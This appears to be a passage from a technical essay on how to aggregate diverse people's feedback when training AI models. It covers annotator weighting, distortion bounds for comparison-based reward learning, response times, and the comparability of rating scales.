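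The worry is most serious when a filter depends on people's motives. A developer that wants its chatbot to answer more questions could call all opposition malicious, and participants would have trouble proving otherwise. The worry is much less serious when the filter is built into the question, as when a survey asks participants only what they want for their own conversations, because nobody has to inspect their motives or throw away their answers.

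Developers already filter what people submit, so refusing to filter anything is hardly an option. Anthropic's researchers, for example, removed offensive statements before counting votes on their public constitution. A developer can limit the power that filtering gives it by announcing the criteria in advance, letting outsiders apply them, and publishing the results with and without the exclusions. In the delicate question, publishing both results would show everyone that the filter changed the winner.

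### Who is affected and who knows more

Facts about the participants can also determine how much each person's input should count. Conitzer and colleagues start from the "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the AI system will affect. It may include small children and animals, who would need others to speak for them. Fleurbaey describes a principle that only the people a decision concerns should make it, though others may offer advice. This would support ignoring Ben's views on what Ana reads. But AI also affects people who don't use it, since someone who never uses chatbots may still be the target of a scam written with one.

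When a question has a correct answer, expertise is a reason to weight people unequally. Suppose a doctor is right 90 percent of the time about whether a drug is safe with alcohol, and two other annotators are each right 60 percent of the time. If all three judge independently and have equal votes, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that the most accurate rule weights each person by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that person's chance of being right. This gives the doctor a weight of about 2.2 and the others 0.4 each, so the doctor decides and the group is right 90 percent of the time.

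If there were ten such annotators instead of two, they could overrule the doctor, but only if at least eight of them agreed. None of this applies to whether adults should be free to take the risk, because a medical degree doesn't make anyone more likely to be right about that.

### Group membership and anonymity

An annotator pool may also contain too many people of one kind. Conitzer and colleagues propose a form of RLHF that uses facts about the participants to correct this.

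1. The developer collects feedback in any form, including free text, and records relevant features of each participant, such as age or country.
2. One model turns each person's feedback into numerical ratings of the responses.
3. A second model learns to predict how a person with given features would rate any response.
4. The developer generates a large set of feature profiles that matches the stakeholder population.
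5. The second model predicts a rating for each profile, and an aggregation rule of the developer's choice combines these into the reward used in training.

If the developer leaves out the features, the second model becomes an ordinary reward model, and groups overrepresented among the annotators have extra influence.

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are under forty, but only half the population is. The younger annotators rate the direct answer 0.8 on average and the cautious one 0.6. The older annotators rate the direct answer 0.3 on average and the cautious one 0.7.

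| | Direct | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the annotators | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Average over the population | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The correction changes the winner by giving each older annotator four times as much influence as each younger one. This violates anonymity, because if a younger and an older annotator swapped ballots, the model's estimates for both age groups would change.

Whether this is unfair depends on whom the developer should treat equally. If annotators are a sample standing in for the public, the developer owes equal treatment to members of the public, and each of them counts the same in the corrected average. Pollsters weight their samples for this reason. Giving extra weight to expertise is harder to reconcile with equality, because some members of the public then count for more than others.

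Conitzer and colleagues also suggest running the procedure whenever a user sends a prompt, instead of during training. The model would write many candidate responses and choose among them by simulating a vote of the people the prompt affects. A question about farming in Senegal could then have a different electorate from one about British schools. Someone would have to define the electorate for every prompt, and that choice could determine the answer before the simulated vote.

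They describe these designs without testing them. How well the designs work would depend largely on which features the developer records. If older annotators disagree with one another mainly because of religion, a model that knows only their ages may predict much the same rating for all of them. The simulated population would then have the right number of older people but not their range of opinions.

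## How much is lost when only comparisons are collected

Supporters of collecting scores, grades, reasons or facts about people all believe that comparisons leave out something important. A developer also needs to know how much worse the model turns out without that information. Theorists have studied this loss most closely for strength of preference, because they can compare the total welfare produced by the response a rule picks with the highest total any available response would produce.

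In case I of the delicate question, where everyone values the cautious answer at 0.9, a rule that picks the direct answer achieves a total of 60, and the best possible total is 90, which is 1.5 times as large. In case II, a rule that picks the cautious answer achieves 10 when the best possible total is 60, a ratio of 6. A developer who knows only the rankings does better with the direct answer. The cautious answer's total cannot exceed 100, so the ratio for the direct answer is at most 100/60, or about 1.67.

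The distortion of a rule is the worst such ratio it can produce:

distortion = the largest value, over all populations, of (highest total welfare of any option) / (total welfare of the option the rule picks).

A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best option. When rules use only rankings, distortion is very high. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reviews results showing that the distortion of any rule without a random element grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, and that the Borda rule's distortion is infinite. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices and which few theorists recommend, has the lowest distortion of these rules.

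### Hesitation as a sign of weak preference

Those results assume that a participant always picks the response she prefers, however slight her preference. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people are less consistent when two responses are close. Each participant values every response between 0 and 1, and the chance that she picks X over Y is

1 / (1 + exp(−η × (her value for X − her value for Y))).

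This is the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to each person separately. The number η (eta) measures how reliably choices follow preferences. At η = 4.6, a participant picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99 percent of cases, but over a response worth 0.9 in only 61 percent.

With this much hesitation, the hundred people's comparisons are no longer the same in cases I and II.

| Share of choices | Case I | Case II |
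|---|---|---|
| Direct (A) over cautious (B) | 37% | 75% |
| Cautious (B) over refusal (C) | 75% | 37% |
| Direct (A) over refusal (C) | 60% | 60% |

The cautious answer now beats both rivals in case I, and the direct answer beats both in case II. Majority contests and the Borda rule therefore pick the option with the highest total in each case, although nobody reported how strong their preferences were. If people hesitate in this way, their comparisons contain more information about strength of preference than the underlying rankings do.

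### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Hesitation does not reveal everything. The next table shows two populations of a hundred people, again with η = 4.6.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 participants | Prefer X by 0.48 and pick it 90% of the time | Prefer Y by 0.48 and pick X 10% of the time |
| 80 participants | Prefer Y by 0.09 and pick X 40% of the time | Prefer X by 0.09 and pick X 60% of the time |
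| Share of all choices for X | 50% | 50% |
| Total welfare of X minus that of Y | About +2.5 | About −2.5 |

X is the better choice for population 1 and Y for population 2, but in both populations the comparisons split evenly between X and Y. If each participant answers only once, collecting more comparisons would not help tell the populations apart.

This happens because the formula relating strength of preference to the chance of picking X is a curve. The 20 people's preference is more than five times as strong as the 80 people's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50 percent. If the formula were a straight line, we could calculate the average strength from the win rate. Halpern and colleagues point out that examples like this one are possible with any formula that isn't a straight line.

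*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that if two descriptions of a population predict the same anonymous comparisons on each prompt, a developer cannot tell them apart by adding more prompts. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual fitting method, minimising a penalty over the data, cannot reliably estimate how much participants' preference gaps vary unless the developer knows which annotator gave which answer.

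Standard reward learning also gives too little weight to strong preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a case where 70 percent of users slightly prefer one option and 30 percent strongly prefer the other. The fitted reward favours the first option however strongly the 30 percent feel. In a simplified setting, they show that the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's preferences, with the most weight on people whose choices are hardest to predict. On a single pair, someone who picks her favourite with probability p gets a weight of p × (1 − p). The weight therefore falls as her preference gets stronger, from 0.24 when p is 60 percent to 0.01 when p is 99 percent.

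### The best guarantee from comparisons

Gölz and colleagues work out how large the loss can get. If each participant makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is about η/2 when η is large. Standard reward learning, without the penalty for drifting from the original model, picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is at most the square of this expression, so it grows no faster than η². For large η it is at least about η, twice the best possible figure.

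| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantee gets worse as participants become more reliable, because someone who almost never errs will pick a response she slightly prefers nearly as often as one she greatly prefers. We therefore learn little from her choices about how strong her preferences are.

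Populations like this one set the limit. At η = 4.6, two people in a hundred value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The other 98 value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.0087. The two pick the special response 99 percent of the time and the 98 pick it 49 percent of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish the special response from the rest, and a rule that guesses among many responses will almost certainly miss it. The special response has a total value of 2 and each of the others has 0.85, a ratio of 2.34.

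Maximal lotteries, the random choices among responses that no other lottery beats on average, achieve the best possible guarantee. The proof begins by drawing a straight line above the curve that links preferences to choices. If W stands for average utility, this gives

(share picking X over Y) − 1/2 ≤ η × (L × W(X) − ℓ × W(Y)),

where L is 1/4, the steepest slope of the curve, and ℓ is its average slope between a preference gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Now let X be the response that the lottery draws and Y the response with the highest welfare. The lottery wins at least half its contests against Y, so the left side is zero or more. It follows that W(Y) is at most L/ℓ times the lottery's average utility, and L/ℓ equals the expression for the best guarantee. The Borda rule knows only how each response does against an average opponent. The proof for Borda therefore has to compare both the winner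 and the best response with that opponent, and it incurs the factor L/ℓ twice.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. It sets up a game in which two players each submit a model, both models answer a prompt, and a random participant picks the better answer. The goal is a model that wins at least half the time against any opponent. A computer can solve this game directly when the list of possible responses is short, but for open-ended text, developers approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself. They never have to reduce people's preferences to one score per response.

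### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from where it started. Under such a limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best model within that limit, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with η.

In one example, most comparisons involve a response c that the original model almost never gives. The rewards for two other responses, a and b, therefore depend mainly on how often people prefer each one to c. A tiny minority loves b, which gives b a slightly better record against c, although a has a much higher average utility. Training cannot make c common without moving the model too far from the original, so it favors whichever of a and b has the higher reward, which is b.

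In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this result to the mismatch between the responses people compare and those the original model gives. They study a version of reward learning that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to η times the logarithm of the mismatch, so distortion is only about three times as high when responses are a thousand times too common in the data as when they are ten times too common. Without a mismatch, the distortion is proportional to η, as it is for the best possible rule. A developer can avoid much of the danger by asking people to compare responses drawn from the model it is about to train.

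The way the developer pairs responses also affects how much is lost. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard reward learning has no upper limit if some pairs come up more often than the popularity of each response alone would explain. They apply this result to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the same formula as standard reward learning and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

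### From worst cases to real models

Gölz and colleagues call a distortion of 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee", though it allows a model to deliver only 43 percent of the achievable welfare. Such a loss requires an unusual population, in which a few enthusiasts face a large majority that barely cares. The bounds also assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and the same η for everyone. A real reward model must predict preferences on prompts nobody has judged, and its mistakes on those prompts could easily matter more than the missing intensities.

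The ratios also depend on what counts as zero, so measuring distortion requires a common zero, which the utilitarian rule does not need. If everyone in case I valued every answer at 1 more, the totals for the direct and cautious answers would be 160 and 190, and the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.19. The direct answer would still give the hundred people 30 fewer units of welfare than the cautious one.

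Comparisons can be enough when people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that in this case, the response that wins more than half the comparisons also has the higher average utility. Standard reward learning can still rank the responses wrongly. They propose the sign estimator, which fits rewards to agree with as many comparisons as possible, without requiring larger margins for more lopsided votes.

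The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. With 200,000 comparisons, standard reward learning ranked roughly 13 percent of pairs differently from the average utility. The sign estimator ranked less than 8 percent differently, although the simulated preferences were not symmetric.

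This is some of the most direct evidence about ordinary prompts, and it suggests that the typical error is modest and that better fitting can remove part of it. But the simulated people differed fairly little, by about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, and real people may differ more on contested subjects. The count of disagreements also gives an error on a near tie the same weight as a serious mistake, so it does not measure how much the errors reduce welfare.

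### Two answers from the same person

Halpern and colleagues observe that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one in which half the people strongly prefer each response. This matters to anyone who cares about inequality. A response that gives everyone a utility of 2 has the same total utility as one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, but many people would choose the first.

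A second answer helps distinguish indifferent people from people with a preference, if the developer records that both answers came from the same person. Suppose each participant judges X and Y twice, independently. Indifferent people would repeat their first answer half the time, while people who pick their favourite 90 percent of the time would repeat it 82 percent of the time. In practice, people would remember their first answer, so a developer would ask about a different pair.

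Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per participant can identify the full mix of preference types in a population. A developer who knew this mix could apply whatever welfare rule it liked. A single graded comparison, which records whether a preference is strong or weak, also works. Their theorem rests on three main assumptions:

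- A participant's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features.
- Everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more about responses in general than anyone else does.
- The developer can find a pair of responses that tests any combination of features.

Under these assumptions, even one comparison per participant is enough to maximise total welfare. In Ge and colleagues' model, people who care little about the difference between X and Y must care more about something else, and comparisons of other responses will show what it is. In the example of populations 1 and 2, by contrast, the 80 people could care little about that difference without caring more about anything else.

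Without such assumptions, two answers per person may not be enough to tell two populations apart. If everyone in populations 1 and 2 compared X and Y twice, 29 percent of each population would pick X both times. A third answer would distinguish them, because about 20 percent of population 1 would pick X all three times, compared with 17 percent of population 2.

The developer must also be willing to act on what it learns. Gölz and colleagues prove that extra comparisons do not improve the guarantee for any rule that avoids responses that lose to every other response by a majority. Most well-regarded voting rules avoid such responses. To do better, a developer would sometimes have to train the model to give one of them because a few people care about it so much. Someone who regards comparisons as votes would say that this overrules the voters.

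Linking answers can also fail to help in practice. Aouad and colleagues drew thousands of users, with repeats, from the 200 simulated people and had each user judge five pairs. A method that linked each user's five answers and sorted users into two groups did better than standard reward learning but worse than the sign estimator, which ignored which answers came from the same user. Sorting users into three or five groups gave worse results than sorting them into two.

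### Choosing the best of three

A developer can instead show people three responses and ask which is best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies what the developer can learn from the answers about which responses appeal to the same people.

An old puzzle about buses shows why pairwise comparisons are not enough to predict choices among three options. In it, half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and those who take red buses are evenly divided between two companies. When all three buses are available, half the travellers should still choose blue. But because every pair splits evenly, the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to three options, predicts that only a third will. It cannot represent the fact that the two red buses appeal to the same people.

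Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution across the population, the bell curve extended to many responses at once. They prove that pairwise comparisons are compatible with infinitely many patterns of correlation, while best-of-three choices identify a single pattern. The overall scale of utilities remains unknown because it can't be inferred from people's choices. For estimating the pattern from a limited sample, they also assume that every possible ordering of any three responses occurs reasonably often.

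They then tried to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data in which all items were equally popular on average but tastes were strongly correlated, the best-of-three model was right 79 percent of the time and the standard model 50 percent. On real preferences about sushi, jokes and films, the two models had the same typical accuracy in 14 of 16 tests. Of the other two, the best-of-three model was two percentage points better in one and one point worse in the other. Differences in average popularity mattered much more in these data than correlations in taste did.

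Correlations were more useful for choosing several items at once. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard model picked two cuts of tuna, which tend to please the same people. The best-of-three model picked sea urchin and one cut of tuna, and more people found their favourite on that menu. A developer who plans to offer users a choice of several models has a similar problem.

### Response times

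The time people take to answer may also reveal how strongly they feel, and recording it takes no extra effort from them. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy impressions of two options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The evidence reaches the threshold sooner when the preference is strong. Without the response times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula.

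Response times would distinguish population 1 from population 2. In population 1, the 20 people who strongly prefer X answer faster on average than the other 80. Those 20 make 18 of every 50 choices of X but only 2 of every 50 choices of Y, so choices of X take about 8 percent less time on average. In population 2, choices of Y are faster.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time, and average the results. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true average, even if every participant is anonymous and answers only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times also help a reward model adapt to people it has not seen before, which choices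 alone are not enough for in general. Earlier work, including *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), used response times mainly to learn preferences from fewer questions.

Echenique and colleagues' proposed method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. They estimate it from the fastest answers, because strength of preference has little effect on how common very fast answers are. If thresholds differ, a hasty person can appear to have stronger preferences than a careful person who cares just as much. Reading time causes a similar problem, since people need longer to judge two long responses than two short ones, regardless of how strongly they prefer one. Echenique and colleagues suggest adjustments for both problems.

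The method did as well as a version that knew the true threshold, both on artificial data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between rewards received at different times. Estimates from choices alone stayed wrong however much data was added. Nobody can yet repeat the test on the standard datasets of preferences between model responses, because those datasets do not record how long people took to choose.

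## Whether one person's scores can be compared with another's

Response times and extra answers can help show how strongly a participant prefers one response to another. To add her preference to other people's, a developer must also assume that a preference of a given strength matters as much for her as for them. Robbins held that no observation could support this assumption. Some of his critics think people can compare lives by imagining themselves in them. Others think rough comparisons are good enough, or that a comparison is an ethical choice that requires no measurement.

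### Imagining being someone else

Arrow had called such comparisons meaningless in his book, but in its second edition, published in 1963, he discussed judgments of what he called extended sympathy. An example is "It is better to be Ana when the chatbot refuses than to be Ben when it answers directly." To make this judgment, a person has to imagine having Ben's tastes and needs, not just being in his situation with her own. If she ranks every combination of a person and a response in this way, she is comparing people's levels of welfare.

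Harsanyi also used risk to compare different people's gains. Suppose a judge must choose between a direct answer and a refusal, knowing she will then become either Ana or Ben with equal probability. If she thinks Ana would gain more from the direct answer than Ben would lose, she should choose it. If she had an equal chance of becoming each of a hundred people, the same reasoning would lead her to the option with the largest total gain.

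Harsanyi also gave an argument that needs no judge. If everyone's preferences and society's obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and *Welfarist Control Design* points out that comparisons between people enter the result through them.

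Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we could hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. But judges may compare the same two people differently. For example, someone who has never been seriously ill may underestimate how much a clear medical answer is worth to a patient. If a developer asks many judges and they disagree, it has to combine their comparisons, and Sen notes that this looks like a social choice problem itself.

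### Partial comparability

Sen's own reply, partial comparability, needs only rough comparisons like the one between Nero and the other Romans. To apply it, the developer gives each participant a weight, which says how much a point on her scale is worth, and considers every set of weights it finds reasonable. Option X ranks above option Y if

(Ana's weight × her gain from X) + (Ben's weight × his gain from X) + … > 0

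for every one of those sets, where a loss counts as a negative gain.

If the developer accepts only one set of weights, it can rank every pair of options, as the utilitarian rule does. If it accepts all positive weights, it can rank X above Y only when X is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Narrowing the range of weights between these extremes lets the developer rank more pairs.

Suppose that moving from Y to X raises Ana's score by 30 points and Ben's by 10, and lowers Carla's by 20. The developer doesn't know what anyone's points are worth, but it is willing to limit how much more one person's point can be worth than another's. The table fixes the smallest weight at 1.

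| Limit on the ratio between two people's weights | Possible weighted totals for X over Y | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | X is better |
| 1.5 | 10 to 40 | X is better |
| 3 | −20 to 100 | Undecided |

The total is lowest when Carla has the largest weight and the others have the smallest. X stays ahead as long as the limit is below 2, the total gain of 40 divided by the total loss of 20. The same division gives the break-even ratio for any pair of options. In case I of the delicate question, the ratio is six because forty people gain a total of 36 from moving from the direct answer to the cautious one, while the other sixty lose a total of 6.

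This test is severe because it assumes that everyone on the losing side has the most valuable points. In a large group, differences between individuals largely cancel out unless they correlate with the side people take. In case I, ten of the sixty could have points worth ten times as much as everyone else's, and the cautious answer would still have the larger total. A developer should therefore worry mainly about differences between the average members of the two sides.

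### Comparisons as ethical choices

Some theorists are happy to treat comparisons as moral decisions, provided that someone makes them deliberately. Piacquadio (2016), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, shows how an analyst can make one by accident. In his example, two analysts study the same two people and agree on their utilities:

- Person 1: consumption^(2/3) × leisure^(1/3)
- Person 2: consumption^(1/3) × leisure^(2/3)

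Both analysts recommend the policy with the highest total utility, but one records consumption in dollars and the other in thousands of dollars. Using dollars instead of thousands multiplies person 1's utility by 100 and person 2's by 10. The first analyst therefore gives person 1 ten times as much weight relative to person 2 as the second analyst does, and they recommend different policies.

Piacquadio's alternative uses only people's rankings of bundles of goods. Society chooses a series of opportunity sets, each containing the one before, such as everything a person could buy with £100, then with £200, and so on. It measures someone's well-being by the smallest set that contains something she would like as much as what she has. Two people with different tastes are equally well off if this set is the same for both.

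He proves that any ranking that meets three fairness conditions, along with some standard ones, must add up indices built in this way. The fairness conditions are that a gain to someone else can make up for anyone's loss, that no one counts as more deserving than anyone else, and that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one with the same preferences never makes things worse. The indices may give extra weight to the badly off.

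The construction avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses people's opinions of bundles that are not on offer, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. The ethical question then becomes which opportunity sets to choose, since different series of sets can produce different rankings. A developer might adapt the idea by asking participants how many minutes with a human adviser would be as valuable to them as a given response. A minute of advice would then be the common unit, and people could argue about whether it is a fair one. Piacquadio's proof doesn't cover this use, because it concerns goods that society divides among people, whereas a chatbot's policy is the same for everyone.

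### How differently people use rating scales

Whether people use the numbers on a scale the same way is partly an empirical question. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Participants scored responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them.

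In 40 cases, different people happened to score the same response to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people who wrote "hello" received the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. In another 44 cases, the same person scored identical responses, and the average difference was only 5.8 points, with a median of 1. Clumsy use of the slider therefore explains little of the disagreement between people. But most of these duplicates came from two models answering the same message, so they don't show whether someone would give the same score a week later.

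Someone who gives a greeting 21 points may be a harsh scorer or may dislike canned greetings. Kirk and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in people who give low scores throughout. These people may use the slider differently from others, or the models may serve their communities badly. Adjusting everyone's scores to the same average would correct for differences in slider use, but it would also hide the models' failure to serve some communities, and we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

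The adjustment barely changed the ranking of the 21 models. One likely reason is that the software assigned models at random, so harsh and generous scorers affected all the models about equally. When a developer is choosing between two policies, differences in scoring won't even out this way if supporters of one policy tend to use more of the scale than supporters of the other.

In wellbeing surveys, some people use only a few focal values on a scale, such as its ends and its midpoint. Barrington Leigh (2024) finds that education predicts who does this, and income does to a lesser extent. Ignoring this habit has led researchers to underestimate how much income contributes to life satisfaction. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* found important differences in scale use even among Qatar's unusually homogeneous citizens, on questions about economic well-being and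 political influence.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* that adding a constant to each rater's scores, or multiplying them by one, may not be enough to correct these differences. They instead compare scores with a yes-or-no reference, such as trained raters' verdicts on whether a response is unsafe. Suppose the trained raters judge as unsafe 80 percent of the responses that one group scores 3, but only 40 percent of those that another group scores 3. By that standard, a 3 means different things in the two groups. But the trained raters follow the developer's guidelines, so a group that disagrees with those guidelines will appear to misuse the scale. Mishra and colleagues also allow the other members of the public in the study to serve as the reference.

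### Whether the steps on a scale are equal

Even if everyone used a scale identically, the step from 2 to 3 might represent a bigger change than the step from 8 to 9. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that most people's steps are close to equal. They then reproduced more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers and calculated how unequal the steps would have to be to overturn each one.

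In the papers on wellbeing, about a quarter of the estimates could change sign if the steps on the scale were unequal to a plausible degree, and about 60 percent could if the steps were of any size. Relative magnitudes were more fragile. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even when the steps were only slightly unequal. This matters for a developer who adds up scores, because it has to judge whether one person's large gain outweighs several people's small losses.

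### Vignettes and calibration questions

Researchers can correct for differences in how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same thing. In the older method, anchoring vignettes, respondents rate a fictional person as well as themselves. If Ana rates the fictional person's health at 60 and Ben rates it at 80, the researchers treat an 80 from Ben as equivalent to a 60 from Ana. The economist Angus Deaton doubted that respondents are all rating the same thing. They may fill in missing details from their own lives, or may be unable to imagine a life very different from theirs.

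Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore added pictures. Their 3,358 American respondents used sliders from 0 to 100 to answer 18 calibration questions. Nine were vignettes, and the other nine asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on a map. Respondents' answers were related in a simple way:

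rating = shift + stretch × (the average respondent's rating).

Suppose an average respondent would rate two responses 50 and 70. Someone with a shift of −20 and a stretch of 1.5 would rate them 55 and 85, so her 30-point gap corresponds to the average respondent's 20-point gap. Her shift doesn't affect the gap. A developer who only adds up gains therefore needs to correct for stretch, while one who relies on shared grades needs to correct for shift as well.

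About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question. When respondents answered again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90 percent of the variation in stretch remained, compared with about half of the variation in shift. Scale use was related to age, income and education, but it varied much more within demographic groups than between them. This makes totals over large groups more trustworthy, at least when the two sides of a dispute differ mainly in demographics.

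To check the correction against facts, people also rated their own height and weight on the 0–100 scale and reported them in ordinary units. The two sets of answers agreed better after the correction. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction was related to demographics, but it changed several of the results for anxiety.

The pictures may correct only part of the problem. People's average ratings of the pictures correlated at 0.12 with their average ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. Either the vignettes capture habits that the pictures miss, or people's own lives influence how they rate the vignettes. Benjamin and colleagues also found that a few calibration questions give biased and noisy corrections for individuals, so they correct group averages instead. A developer could use their approach to compare the average stretch of two opposing camps,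 but not to assign each participant a reliable weight.

Calibration also does not answer Robbins's objection. If Ana and Ben give the same circle a 60, they use numbers alike for darkness, but we need a further assumption to conclude that 60 points of satisfaction are worth the same to both. The method also assumes that people agree on the order of whatever they are rating, which is plausible for shades of grey but not for answers about abortion.

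Developers who use AI models as annotators face a similar problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how readily each rater labels comments as hateful and places language models on a scale calibrated with human ratings. Every model tested flagged comments more readily than the median person. If a developer replaced some human raters with models and did not adjust for this difference, its labels would become stricter.

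### Whether people give the same judgment twice

A participant's scores are also hard to compare with other people's if her own scores change from one week to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. The 30 people in the first study and the 82 in the second answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

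In the second study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on three easy questions, but only 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial ones. (Someone who answered a question twenty times by flipping a coin would score about 59 percent.) Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often on questions they found difficult. In an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, between 8 and 20 percent of participants changed their answer.

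These participants chose between two options and gave no scores, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by collecting only comparisons. Some of the changes may reflect weak preferences, since a person who sees little difference between two patients has no strong reason to repeat her choice. Random changes also matter less in a total over many people than in a model of one person. Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to the same person's answers from different sessions and found that the models' predictions differed significantly.

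### Four ways to set a common unit

A developer without calibration questions can still rescale people's scores by a rule. Each common rule treats participants equally in a different respect, and different rules can produce different winners. Suppose Ana and Ben each score two responses to 25 prompts, from 0 to 100. Ben gives one response 100 and the other 0 on every prompt. Ana gives both responses 50 on 23 prompts, and 100 and 0 on another. On the last prompt, Ana gives response X 90 and response Y 10, while Ben gives X 0 and Y 100. Ana would pay £5 to get X on that prompt, and Ben would pay £2 to get Y.

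| Method | Ana's preference for X | Ben's preference for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 80 | 100 | Y |
| Fixed range | 0.8 | 1.0 | Y |
| Fixed variance | 6.2 | 2.0 | X |
| Fixed budget of 100 points | 44 | 4 | X |
| Money | £5 | £2 | X |

Fixing the range divides the gaps between each person's scores by the distance between her highest and lowest scores. This assumes that the difference between the best and worst response matters equally to everyone. People who see only small differences between the responses gain, because the method stretches those differences to fill the scale. It disadvantages anyone for whom one of the responses would be a disaster, because that response counts as no worse than anyone else's least favourite.

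Fixing the variance means dividing each person's gaps by the standard deviation of their scores, about 13 for Ana and 50 for Ben. This assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall, and it helps people like Ana, who care about a few prompts and are indifferent to the rest.

A fixed budget helps them even more. The table assumes that Ana and Ben spread 100 points over the prompts in proportion to their gaps, so Ana spends 44 on this one and Ben spends 4 on each. The method assumes that everyone has the same total amount of concern. That is unfair to Ben if all 25 prompts really matter to him, perhaps because he belongs to a group that the chatbot often treats badly. If he instead drags the slider to one end out of habit, the fixed budget corrects for that, but his scores alone don't show which is true.

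Comparing their scores in money means assuming that a pound is worth the same to both of them, so Y would win if Ben became rich enough to offer £8. Caradonna and Raines warn of a related problem in tax policy. In one of their examples, adding up a standard monetary measure of each household's welfare ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding up utilities measured in a common unit.

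*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* combines three of these methods. Its labelers said how much they would pay for better responses out of a fixed total budget, and the researchers then divided each labeler's figures by the standard deviation of those figures. This removes the common unit that money was meant to provide, since a labeler who always offers ten times as much as another ends up with the same numbers. The division is harmless in this paper because the goal is to recover only the developer's preference, but it would be a substantive choice if the labelers represented people with different interests.

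No theorem establishes which unit is right. Caradonna and Raines show that giving everyone's scores the same range and adding them is one of several well-known rules that amount to adding comparable utilities in different units. Another multiplies people's gains over a baseline. The unit then doesn't matter, because doubling all of Ana's numbers doubles the result for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged, but someone has to choose the baseline.

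### When scores are comparable enough

How precise the comparison must be depends on the decision. A developer can first calculate the break-even ratio for the two leading options. If the ratio is 6, the same option would win even if the losing side's points were worth five times as much as the winning side's. If it is 1.2, a modest difference in how the two sides use the slider could reverse the result.

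Calibration questions can then show whether the camps use the slider differently, and asking some participants again a week later would show how much of the gap is noise. The developer should also rescale the scores by several methods, chosen before it sees them. If the same response wins under every method, the developer can act without deciding which unit is correct. It would still be assuming that a point doesn't represent enormously more welfare for one side than for the other, which is the sort of rough judgment people make about Nero.

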